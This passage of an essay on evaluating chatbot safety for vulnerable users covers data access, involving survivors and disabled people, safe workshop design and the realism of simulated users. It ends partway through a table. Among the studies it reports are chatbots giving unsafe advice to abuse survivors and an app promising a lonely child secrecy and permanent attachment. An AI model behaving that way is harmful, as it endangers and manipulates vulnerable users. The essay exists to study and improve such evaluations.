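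This right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Chatbots don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the threshold. But even if the Commission designated the search function, it would still be unclear whether researchers could request private conversations that didn't use it.

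Getting conversations from a company would avoid the bias of donation because it doesn't depend on each user's consent. A random sample could include the woman with the tracker, if she hadn't deleted her question, but she would never have agreed to let researchers read it. An evaluator could reduce this intrusion by giving the company a rubric and a sampling plan. The company would score the conversations on its own servers and release results only for groups large enough to hide any one person. An independent auditor would have to check that the company had followed the plan.

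## Involving survivors and other affected people

A company could test its model on the question about the tracker without the knowledge of the woman who typed it. She would then have no say in what counts as a good answer. Evaluators can instead work with survivors and other affected people, who can take on four roles:

- They can supply prompts, such as a question they once asked or didn't dare to ask.
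- They can write scenarios, which describe a situation and how it develops. For example, a woman asks about a tracker, and her partner walks in before she has read the answer.
- They can judge answers, for instance by saying whether they would follow the advice.
- They can decide what evaluators test, what counts as a failure and what they release.

Affected people may be heavily involved in one part of an evaluation and not at all in another. For example, people with lived experience helped develop *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, but clinicians rated the conversations.

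### The argument for involvement

The argument for involving affected people has two separate premises:

1. Affected people know about situations that outsiders miss, so a set made without them will leave out some failures.
2. People who bear the risk of a bad answer should have a say in what counts as one.

The premise about knowledge is a factual claim, and it mainly supports asking affected people for prompts, scenarios and judgements. It gives evaluators no reason to let those people make decisions once they have shared what they know. Their knowledge also has limits. A survivor may know exactly how her partner reacts to a changed password, but not whether a radio-frequency detector can find a tracker. An advocate who has helped hundreds of survivors may know of more situations than any one survivor does.

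The premise that affected people should have a say is a moral claim, and it would hold even if experts knew everything relevant. Suppose a strong warning about escalation protects some survivors but frightens others out of seeking help. Experts can't use technical knowledge to settle how much weight each effect deserves, and the people who live with the consequences have a good claim to decide. But the premise leaves open who may speak for a group whose members disagree and mostly never take part.

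### What experts and survivors noticed

Prakash and colleagues' study of technology-facilitated abuse is a useful test of the premise about knowledge, because experts and survivors judged answers from the same four chatbots. Survivors had no direct part in choosing the questions. The researchers collected 431 questions from published research, 340 from Reddit and 412 from the question-and-answer site Quora. Only 139 of the questions from published research were even partly in a survivor's words. The researchers wrote the rest of that group from descriptions of abuse. For example, they turned "Spyware installed" into a question about how to tell whether an ex has installed spyware.

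They found 385 questions that met their criteria and selected 193 to cover 17 types of abuse, such as tracking, and 28 means, such as shared phone plans. They set aside 54 that could have come from abusers, which left 139 for the main evaluation. Two researchers rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139. For 43 of those questions, they also rated answers by Claude 3.7 and by Ruth and Aimee, the two chatbots for people in violent relationships. They checked all 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety against guidance from support organisations and technical sources.

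Prakash and colleagues report in their introduction that 81% of answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. In their results, they report that 86% of the 268 answers were imperfect, meaning they fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety. They don't explain the difference, but only the 86% figure includes safety. If both figures cover the same answers, about 5% of answers failed on safety alone.

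There are two reasons to treat the experts' ratings with some caution. First, to stop the specialised chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, from asking questions before they answered, the researchers told both that the user was safe and told Ruth that nobody could monitor the user's device. They told GPT-4o and Claude to prioritise the victim's safety, so the specialised chatbots may look worse than they would in ordinary use. Second, the two raters tested their agreement on 30 answers and considered all of them completely accurate. They later found inaccuracies in 44% to 62% of each chatbot's answers, so the test didn't measure whether they would agree on an inaccurate one.

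Survivors then rated how usable the answers were. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They asked 1,133 people about bad experiences with technology, without mentioning abuse by a partner, to avoid suggesting it. They identified 141 survivors, 114 of whom provided usable ratings. Each rated five answers on how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Screening cost $0.40 per person, or about $450 in total, slightly more than the survey itself, which cost $3.50 per person, or about $400.

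Survivors preferred Aimee, the chatbot that experts considered most dangerous. The experts rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54% of GPT-4o's. But survivors gave Aimee the highest average score for confidence, 2.35 out of 3, and found its advice the easiest to follow. An evaluator who relied only on survivors' ratings could recommend the chatbot whose advice was most likely to cause harm.

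Survivors also didn't rate the answers that experts called perfect as significantly more usable than the rest. However, only 22 of the answers they saw were perfect, and the researchers made this comparison separately for each chatbot. Aimee had two perfect answers with about six ratings between them, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points, larger than the 0.37-point gap in confidence between the highest- and lowest-rated chatbots. The study was therefore too small to show that quality as judged by experts makes no difference to survivors.

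The survivors' comments were more informative than their scores. They mentioned fear of escalation 72 times, which supports the experts' concern about missing warnings. One participant wrote that it would be hard to get a separate phone plan while their spouse paid the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument about why they wanted it. Survivors mentioned technical difficulties 92 times and money 43 times. They also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, most often about those from Ruth, one of which was 692 words long.

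This last complaint conflicts with the experts' criteria. Experts marked answers down for omissions, so a chatbot could score higher by writing more, which might make the answer harder for a frightened person to use. A better rubric might require the most urgent warning at the start and give no credit for extra steps that can wait. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their criteria with survivors or practitioners.

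Experts can disagree about safety too. In the later study by Tabassum and colleagues, three people with training or experience in helping victims judged whether chatbots' advice took risk into account. Their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although a measure less sensitive to lopsided ratings gave 0.71. They settled their differences by discussion, but no panel of survivors took part.

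### Writing scenarios with a fictional person

Survivors can help write a test without describing their own lives. The Mozilla Foundation published an account of a project with Kwanele, a South African organisation that was building a chatbot called Zuzi for survivors of gender-based violence. Zuzi is meant to explain survivors' legal rights and direct them to help.

The project held two online workshops of two hours each. In the first, small groups worked on five scenarios about K, a fictional person looking for legal information and support. They imagined what K would ask and which answers would help most. Each scenario then took an unexpected turn, and the groups considered how the chatbot might fail K and what a better outcome would look like. In the second workshop, participants invented their own characters, tried their scenarios on Zuzi and suggested ways to fix the problems.

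Participants noticed that Zuzi's answers were inconsistent when they rephrased a question. They wanted Zuzi to understand slang, fragments and misspellings in languages other than English. They also pointed out that if the connection dropped, a survivor might have to tell her story again, which could retraumatise her.

An outside evaluator with reliable internet may never think to test what happens when a user's connection drops. Single prompts can't test this, but an evaluator could break off a conversation halfway, resume it, and mark the chatbot down if it makes the user start again.

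The article doesn't report how many people took part or how many were survivors, so we can't tell who contributed which ideas. A workshop with only advocates might have produced much the same list. It would have been less risky, but it would have given survivors no say.

### Deciding what a good result is

*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that gave disabled people more authority. Microsoft researchers paid three organisations to define what good pictures of their members would look like. One Kenyan organisation represented people with vision impairments, another represented people of short stature, and an American one represented people with dwarfism.

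A project leader from each organisation chose about ten pictures and explained why each was a good representation. The leaders grouped these reasons into themes, consulted their members and set out to collect 400 pictures with captions. They then rated about 300 AI-generated images from one to five. Evaluators of chatbots could follow the same steps, using examples of good answers instead of pictures.

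The leaders noticed details that a general test would miss. One of them marked down an image of a person of short stature at a blackboard, partly because the person could easily fall off the stepping stool. The stools that people in her organisation use have a second step. A test that only checked for a stool would have passed the image. The Kenyan organisation preferred the term "people of short stature", while the American one preferred "people with dwarfism". Using a single rubric for both groups could penalise the term that one group prefers.

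But insiders also overlook parts of their own community. The leader from the organisation for people with vision impairments held a workshop for 16 members, all from Nairobi. Some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, and no rural members were there to say whether they agreed. He later visited rural areas, met many visually impaired farmers and added farming as a theme. He said he and his colleagues had assumed visually impaired people didn't farm.

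Microsoft still set many of the terms. The researchers fixed the target of 400 pictures, proposed dividing them evenly into themes and required the organisations to publish the collection. They also removed clearly offensive images before the leaders rated the rest. This spared the leaders from seeing those images but left the worst failures out of their scores.

The work was also demanding, taking each leader three days a week for three months, or nearly 40 days. An organisation can pay staff to do that, but a survivor with only ten safe minutes can't take part this way.

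Disabled people helped design *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of language models. More than 100 took part in online workshops about how AI models harm them, and a smaller group helped turn the results into twelve categories of harm. The team dropped any category that disabled contributors didn't recognise as meaningful. One prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg, because a model had suggested touching the hot pan to check whether the egg was done.

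Four people with experience of disability then judged answers from three models, with two people judging each answer. The two judges disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers, most often about the denial of human rights and advice on identity, such as encouragement to hide a disability. Each tended to rate harms related to their own disability as more serious. Between them, the four had experience of mobility problems, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision, but apparently not of deafness, which the test also covers.

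The two original judges agreed that 67 answers were harmful. An expert in attacking AI models settled their disagreements and labelled another 57 harmful, almost half of the final total of 124. Disabled people decided which kinds of harm the test covered but had less control over the results. Publishing the disputed answers as a separate group, with each side's reasons, would make the expert's influence clearer.

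### Involvement without influence

Evaluators can invite affected people and still ignore what they say. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the term "participation-washing" for inviting people without giving them real power to decide or following up on what they say. For example, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, spent four years introducing a tool that helps staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect, and described the process as a model of responsible governance. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the outside views in the county's official process evaluation came from professionals such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. Affected families' objections to the idea of such a tool don't appear in the official documents, even as objections the county considered and rejected.

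The projects described above gave affected people different amounts of power:

| | Prompts or scenarios | Judging answers | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Only through published quotes and posts | Survivors judged usability | Researchers |
| Mozilla Foundation | Participants wrote scenarios | Participants tried the chatbot | Kwanele |
| Thieme and colleagues | Organisations chose pictures and captions | Project leaders | Organisations on content, Microsoft on format |
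| DisaBench | Disabled experts helped to write prompts | Four people with experience of disability | Disabled contributors on categories, an attack expert on disputed answers |

Evaluators can check for tokenism by asking whether participants who disagreed with them could, for example, have removed a prompt, given the warning about escalation more weight or stopped the release. If not, the evaluators consulted participants but made every decision themselves. Consultation can still improve a test, but evaluators shouldn't present it as endorsement.

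What participants say can also get lost afterwards. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that their findings often end up in written reports and not in tests that developers can rerun on later models. An evaluator could turn each concern into a test case or give participants a written reason for rejecting it. The developer would then run those cases on every new version. Without such a commitment, participants may gain nothing. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) warns that taking part in an evaluation may not immediately improve the models people use.

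Participants are also likely to be easier to reach than people who don't take part. Prakash and colleagues found survivors among people who do paid surveys online, and Kim, Tanase and Mallon recruited through a network for disabled employees, which would miss disabled people without a job. Even recruiting through support services leaves people out. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) notes that expectations about masculinity discourage men from seeking help, so a panel recruited through shelters may include few male survivors.

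This bias matters less when a panel looks for failures than when it makes decisions. One survivor can point out a dangerous situation that everyone else has missed. But if twelve women who have left their abusers vote on how long a warning should be, they may choose a length that suits people who can read undisturbed. A woman who still lives with her abuser may have time for only two sentences. Evaluators should therefore ask a panel to consider the specific situations of people who aren't on it, and shouldn't let it remove a safeguard for those people just because its own members don't need it.

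### Whether trauma research distresses participants

Prakash and colleagues left out survivors' live situations for fear of retraumatising people. Research on how participants react to questions about trauma is mostly reassuring. *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 73,959 adults in 70 samples. Participants felt some immediate distress, but not extreme distress, and those with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder felt more, particularly in interviews. Whatever their history, people generally found taking part a positive experience and didn't regret it. *Participation in Trauma Research* (Griffin, Resick and colleagues) studied survivors of violence, including 260 survivors of domestic violence, and found that the vast majority tolerated participation very well.

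Many people can be upset by taking part in research even when the average response is reassuring. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distressing effects, with a middle range of 4% to 50%. If each person in a workshop of twelve had an independent 25% chance of becoming distressed, three would be distressed on average, and the chance that nobody would be is about 3%.

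Evaluators shouldn't assume that survivors will find reading easier than talking, especially if the text is a chatbot's answer that blames the victim. *The LifeStories project* followed up people who had lived in Swiss care institutions as infants. The researchers arranged counselling for six of them (5%), five of whom had just seen archived information from that time.

People who expect to be upset may also stay away. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, students in Northern Ireland who took a survey about sexual trauma reported similar benefits and drawbacks whether or not they had experienced it. But the advertisements for the survey had named the topic. Such a warning is necessary, and it may have reduced distress partly by putting off the people most likely to feel it.

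These studies measure how people feel about taking part, but not whether an abuser finds out and retaliates. DiLillo writes in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study* (2015), a summary of the meta-analysis, that participants in well-conducted research are in a safe environment and can stop at any time. A survivor whose partner reads her phone may have neither protection. The danger of discovery is therefore a strong reason not to approach survivors who are still being monitored, even though fear of distress is a weak reason to exclude all survivors.

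### A safer prompt-writing workshop

Bellini and colleagues treat all research with at-risk users as an intervention, because even a survey can change what happens to the people who answer it. They identified 36 safety practices in a review of 196 works and combined these with their own experience to recommend six strategies. The review records what researchers reported doing but doesn't show whether it prevented harm. Of the 196 works, 53 reported no safety practices, and only 32 clearly explained what the researchers did and why.

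An evaluator could use this advice to plan a workshop in which survivors of abuse write prompts about trackers:

1. Identify the threats. Together with an advocate, the evaluator writes down who might attack a participant, what he can do, what he wants, how much harm he could cause and how likely that is. If there is a tracker in her car, for example, driving to the workshop would reveal where it is. The evaluator should update this assessment as circumstances change.

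2. Choose the least risky method that can answer the question. The evaluator starts with published research and advocates, and invites survivors only for what these sources can't provide. People who are no longer in danger are usually a safer choice. Bellini and colleagues describe a study that interviewed activists living abroad instead of those within reach of the government. But relying only on stand-ins can further silence people who rarely get to speak for themselves.

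3. Recruit without exposing anyone. A shelter worker could mention the workshop in private to people who seem safe enough to attend. Posters, mass emails and calendar invitations shouldn't identify the participants as survivors. The worker must also make clear that refusing won't affect the help they get, because people may confuse research with the service itself.

4. Agree on safe contact. The evaluator asks each person which channel, name and times to use, and what to do if someone else answers. By default there should be no voicemails or reminders. The workshop could take place somewhere participants already go for another reason. Participants should be able to choose between speaking, writing and having someone take notes, and may use a false name.

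5. Pay people without leaving a trace. Bellini and colleagues recommend fair payment but don't explain how to hide it. A bank transfer or an emailed gift card leaves a record, and unexplained cash can also raise questions at home. Participants could choose between cash, a voucher for a shop they already use, and money that the shelter keeps for them. The evaluator should agree with the finance department beforehand that the shelter can confirm payments without giving names.

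6. Plan for distress. Participants should know the subject in advance and write about a fictional person. A counsellor should be available during the workshop and afterwards. The evaluator should also check that everyone knows they can stop. In a study of young people by Chu et al., described in *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, researchers used questions such as whether participants had to answer everything. Only three of the 186 participants judged the experience negatively.

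7. Make withdrawal possible. Each participant could choose a word to memorise, which the evaluator stores with her prompts in place of her name. She could later use it to have them deleted. Before release, she should be able to check the final wording through the shelter and remove details that her partner might recognise. The evaluator must explain that nobody can recall every copy of a prompt after publication.

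8. Settle ownership before anyone writes. A written agreement should cover who may use the prompts, whether a company may train models on them and who can refuse publication. The shelter could hold the rights on behalf of the group, so that no participant has to sign a public document. The evaluator should also check that the finished set doesn't teach abusers new methods or reveal how survivors protect themselves.

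9. Look after the staff. Repeated accounts of abuse can traumatise researchers, and abusers may harass or follow them. The budget should include training, counselling and time to talk after each session. Staff shouldn't use their personal phone numbers. The DisaBench team limited sessions for its annotators to between 60 and 90 minutes and let them pass on categories that upset them, which would also work for people who score answers about abuse.

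The evaluator and the shelter should also agree beforehand on what would make them cancel the workshop. If a participant's partner found out about it, for example, the advocate should take over contact with the participant and the evaluator should stop collecting prompts. The shelter needs to be able to cancel without the evaluator's agreement, because an evaluator who has spent months preparing has a reason to carry on.

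## Whether synthetic prompts and simulated users are realistic

Even a careful workshop exposes survivors to some risk. An evaluator can avoid that risk by using synthetic prompts, which a language model writes instead of a person with the need they describe, or simulated users, which are language models that play a person over a whole conversation. But the test results may not hold for real people.

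### The case for synthetic prompts

With synthetic prompts, a survivor doesn't have to write to a researcher, so there is no message for her partner to find. Language models can also supply situations that real collections rarely contain. For example, few of the health workers' questions from Rwanda were about gender-based violence, and a model could write hundreds more in minutes. Yu and colleagues used synthetic dialogues to fill such gaps in YAIR.

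Synthetic prompts are also easier to publish because there is usually no writer to trace, but they can still be dangerous to release. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers but withheld the full scenarios because some involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse.

Simulated users also make it possible to run the same crisis twice with different reactions, which researchers couldn't do with a real teenager. In SAFE-Teen, when a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and had the simulated teenager accept the limit in one copy and push back in the other. Pushing back raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for help with substance misuse and for mental health diagnoses.

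Consulting parents doesn't remove the need for synthetic prompts or simulated users. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) notes that guardians and children may want different things, for instance about privacy. Instead of consulting guardians, it asked 19 practitioners who work with young people to assess synthetic conversations based partly on real cases of harm.

### Four kinds of realism

A synthetic evaluation set can be realistic in four ways:

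- Realistic language: the prompts read like messages from the people concerned.
- Realistic situations: the set contains their problems in the right proportions.
- Realistic conversation: a simulated user reveals facts, argues and gives up when a real person would.
- Realistic results: models fail as often, on the same points and in the same order as they do with real people.

An evaluation can give misleading results if its prompts aren't worded the way real users would word them. The woman with the tracker might type only "find tracker in car", while a model playing her might mention her partner and ask how to find it safely. Both details are hints that the answer needs a warning, so a chatbot could warn the simulated woman but not the real one.

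Realistic results matter most, because the point of an evaluation is to predict how models will treat people. Clumsy prompts that exposed the same failures as real ones would be more useful than natural prompts that made a dangerous model look safe. But researchers seem to test this kind of realism least, because it requires real people to use the same models, which simulation is meant to avoid.

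A model can judge search results well but imitate users poorly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and their queries almost never retrieved the same passages as real users' queries. But when a model judged the relevance of the results, its ranking of search systems had a rank correlation of up to 0.91 with NIST's. This agreement reflects the model's performance as a judge, so it doesn't show that unrealistic simulated users are harmless.

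As with forum posts, evaluators who only want to find failures can use a less realistic set. If a chatbot tells a simulated survivor to confront her partner, that advice is dangerous as long as a real person could have asked the same question.

### Simulated and real customers

The clearest comparisons between simulated and real users come from customer service, where researchers can recruit people without endangering them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used part of τ-Bench, a test in which an AI agent helps an online shop's customers change or return orders. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gives the customer all the required information. A language model normally plays the customer.

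The researchers first had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer, five times per task. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of these tasks with the same agent. Eight of the study's nine groups had about 40 people each, and the group of older speakers of African American Vernacular English had only 22.

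The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. Its average with simulated customers was 50%, because the researchers had chosen the tasks evenly across the range. The simulation therefore looks almost right overall, but it was often wrong about particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Where it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. These errors partly cancel out in the average, so the researchers also calculated

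calibration error = average of |success with people − success with simulated customers|

across the six levels, weighted by the number of conversations at each. The result for Americans was 15.1 points.

Part of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If an agent completes a task one time in five, it still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks in the 0% group were therefore probably not hopeless, and even a perfect simulated customer would have looked too pessimistic about them. This doesn't easily explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew on the same tasks:

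| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
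| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would miss that the agent serves speakers of African American Vernacular English worse. The gap between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant.

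Simulated customers were also too polite, using expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. They asked questions in 19% of messages, compared with 10% for people. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each type, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only about a quarter of those with people. Most of the failures with people came from the customer's side, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might fix the agent's errors and overlook how easily people misunderstand it.

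An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

The human participants were also playing a part, though. They hadn't bought anything and had little reason to persist, which may explain some of their mistakes. Because Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, their study can't show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly.

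*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 models playing customers. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people in areas such as style, disclosure and reactions to errors. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated customers tended to give all their information at once and to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate.

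Simulated users who are easier to help than real ones could hide the failures that matter most to vulnerable users. If a simulated survivor of domestic abuse explains in her first message that her partner reads her phone, the chatbot doesn't have to ask about that risk or anticipate it.

### Simulated people as stereotypes

Evaluators often give a simulated user an identity by listing traits such as age, sex and politics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the traits of real respondents to two surveys, one of American attitudes and one of values in 63 countries, and asked how each person would answer. For comparison, they built a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with the same traits.

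The lookup table was right 58.9% of the time on American attitudes. The best language model only matched it, while logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2%. On the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the language models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they had to give a single answer.

This weakness matters little for an evaluation set, which doesn't have to predict what a particular person would say. It matters more that the models exaggerated the link between identity and opinion. Chen and colleagues measured that link with

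η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

which is 0 if a person's group reveals nothing about the answer and 1 if it determines the answer completely. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60% to 69%.

An invented example shows how this could distort an evaluation set. Suppose that half of all survivors live with their abuser, and that 60% of these survivors and 40% of the others are afraid to call the police. Where a survivor lives then explains little of the variation:

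η² = 0.1² ÷ 0.25 = 4%

If a model exaggerated the figures to 95% and 5%, the result would be

η² = 0.45² ÷ 0.25 = 81%

Half of all survivors would be afraid to call the police in both cases, so checking the overall average would not reveal a problem. But among survivors who live with their abuser, the share willing to call would fall from 40% to 5%. The evaluation set might then barely test whether a chatbot can tell a woman who lives with her abuser how to call safely.

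Chen and colleagues found that averages can hide this problem. When they asked for the probability of each answer, most of the models reproduced the overall spread of opinion quite well. But a team that used the models' single answers or probabilities to find the group with the strongest attitude would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. An evaluator who asked simulated users which group most needs testing could make the same mistake.

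The study covers survey answers and short lists of traits, so richer descriptions might work better. Professionals wrote detailed vulnerability profiles for Kempermann and colleagues, but a model playing one of those clients would still have to invent how the person talks and what they hold back.

### KORA's simulated children

KORA is a public benchmark for child safety that relies on simulated children. It covers 26 risks, including self-harm and eating disorders, for children aged 7–9, 10–12 and 13–17. KORA's code repository, which still lists 25 risks, describes how the test works:

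1. GPT-4o writes short outlines for each combination of a risk, an age band and one of ten motivations. This gives 750 combinations with eight outlines each, or 6,000 outlines.
2. GPT-5.2 turns each outline into a full scenario, and an automatic check rejects faulty ones.
3. DeepSeek V3.2 plays the child. It writes an opening message and two replies, so the chatbot answers three times.
4. GPT-5.2 grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary.

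Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average, and that their scores rose by an average of 26 points when the instructions gave the child's age. In *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, KORA tested 11 apps with the same kind of simulated child, and 47% of 1,144 conversations failed. One app promised a lonely 10-year-old that it would never leave her and would keep her secret. That answer would be a failure even if the child's message was not perfectly realistic.

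Experts validated KORA's scenarios, but the realism of its simulated children is much less certain. KORA acknowledges that they may not talk to AI the way real children do. The conversations are also too short to show an attachment that builds over weeks.

KORA can match its simulated children to US census figures for age, gender, family income and ethnicity. But it assigns each trait separately, so the set could have the right number of poor children and the right number of Black children without having the right number of poor Black children. The census also has no data on what children ask chatbots. Only AI companies can see that, so Herlin wants them to share anonymised usage data.

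Without such data, it is unclear whether the models with the best scores are also the safest for real children. Very large differences between models are more likely to appear with real children too. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models and 13% for Mistral's, and the simulated child would have to be very unrealistic to produce that gap by itself. A difference of a few points could easily depend on how the simulated child talks.

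### Simulated patients and clinicians' ratings

Researchers who simulate people in mental distress have often asked clinicians to check the results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as seeking help with a risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played these users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots.

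Twenty-seven clinicians rated exchanges from these conversations 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. They thought 44% of the exchanges sounded genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial. The chatbots behaved significantly less worryingly with simulated users who had the same six aims but were psychologically healthy, which suggests that the vulnerabilities affected the chatbots' behavior.

The simulated patients had instructions to draw out unsafe answers, and each conversation ended when they got one or after ten exchanges. Real patients don't usually try to make a chatbot fail. The test is therefore good at finding dangerous responses but poor at estimating how often patients receive them, even if each message sounds natural.

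In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the simulated users in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 for how the users presented themselves and 3 for how they communicated. The users were instructed how openly to disclose their risk, but the clinicians' impression of that openness matched the instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. Most mismatches were by one level. If a user who should conceal suicidal thoughts reveals them too readily, the test becomes easier.

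*VERA-MH* (2026) points out that clinicians may be most familiar with talk therapy, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A clinician might therefore rate a message as realistic because it sounds like something a patient would say in a therapy session.

Twelve clinicians wrote SAFE-Teen's 106 basic scenarios and checked each other's work for realistic ages, wording and risk. Four of them compared two models that might play the teenager. Of the 12 ratings for GPT-5.6 Terra, seven were "very realistic" and five were "mostly realistic". The clinicians knew all the conversations were simulated, so these ratings don't show whether they could have told them from real ones. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents validated the replies.

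SAFE-Teen's headline failure rate was 43.3% without special instructions and 24.9% when the chatbot was told that the user was a teenager and given safety guidance. But a chatbot failed a criterion for a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions. As with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's high-risk conversations, more chances to fail mean a higher rate, so these figures don't measure how often a single conversation goes wrong, even with simulated teenagers.

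### The same test built by people and by a model

In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) directly compare a model with people from the communities that a test concerns, which few studies do. They started from surveys in which LGBTQ+ and Jewish people described stereotypes about themselves. People with relevant experience extracted the stereotypes from the answers and put them into pairs of sentences, such as "All Jews are greedy" and "All Christians are greedy". A language model's bias score was the share of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

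The researchers then had GPT-3.5-Turbo extract stereotypes from the same survey answers and built a second version of each test. They had good reason to try this, because human annotators spend hours reading about hatred of their own communities. The researchers also gave the model an advantage by telling it how many stereotypes to extract from each answer.

If the human-built and model-built tests measured the same thing, models that scored high on one would also score high on the other. Across 20 models, scores on the human-built test explained 73% of the variation in scores on the model-built test about Jewish people, but only 14% on the one about LGBTQ+ people, and none for stereotypes about lesbians.

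GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more than 30% of the stereotypes in the LGBTQ+ set and reversed the meaning of another 6%. Among lesbians' answers, it reversed nearly 30%. Many of these women had reported that men catcalled them, and the model turned this into sentences such as "Lesbians catcall others". An automatic similarity check could easily miss such errors, because the reversed sentences use nearly the same words as the originals.

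GPT-3.5-Turbo is now obsolete, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models can be biased towards themselves when they write the test, and that this alone can change which model ranks first. The bias doesn't depend on a model being weak, and it gets worse if the same model also scores the answers. Evaluators should therefore avoid using a model to write prompts for a comparison that includes it.

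### Checking a synthetic set against real people

Evaluators can find out how far to trust a synthetic set by comparing it with a small real sample. For questions about trackers, they could proceed as follows:

1. Keep real prompts back. Before generating anything, the evaluator collects perhaps 100 prompts with the writers' permission, for example through a shelter. The model that writes the synthetic prompts must never see them, or it could copy their style and make the comparison look better than it should.

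2. Compare the language. The evaluator measures length, spelling mistakes, politeness and how many facts each message contains. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) hid the last message of 998 real chatbot users and had GPT-5 reconstruct it. On a five-point scale of how much they resembled a user's style, the real messages scored 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The largest difference was in how the messages paced information.

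3. Compare the situations. Two people sort both sets by the circumstances that change the right answer, such as whether the abuser lives in the house. A situation that makes up 3% of real prompts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 100. If it appears there but not among 1,000 synthetic prompts, the evaluator has found a gap.

4. Compare the conversations. The evaluator cuts donated conversations off before one of the person's replies and has the simulated user write the next message. The comparison should cover whether the person disclosed something, objected or left, because a simulated user can imitate someone's wording without behaving like them. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), giving simulators examples of real messages made their wording more similar for 11 of 12 models, but improved each measure of behavioural signals for only three of ten.

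5. Compare the models' failures. Several chatbots answer both sets, and the same people score all the answers with the same rubric, without knowing which prompts are real.

6. Ask affected people to judge blind. The evaluator shows them a real and a synthetic prompt in random order and asks which one a person wrote. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 360 participants, who also saw the real user's earlier messages. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, with a margin of error of about 10 points for 100 independent judgements. Affected people should also say what gave the synthetic prompts away and which situations are missing.

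7. Publish the gap. Readers need the failure rates on both sets, the margins of error and a description of who supplied the real prompts.

Suppose that the comparison of models' failures gives these results:

| | Bad answers, 1,000 synthetic prompts | Bad answers, 100 real prompts |
|---|---|---|
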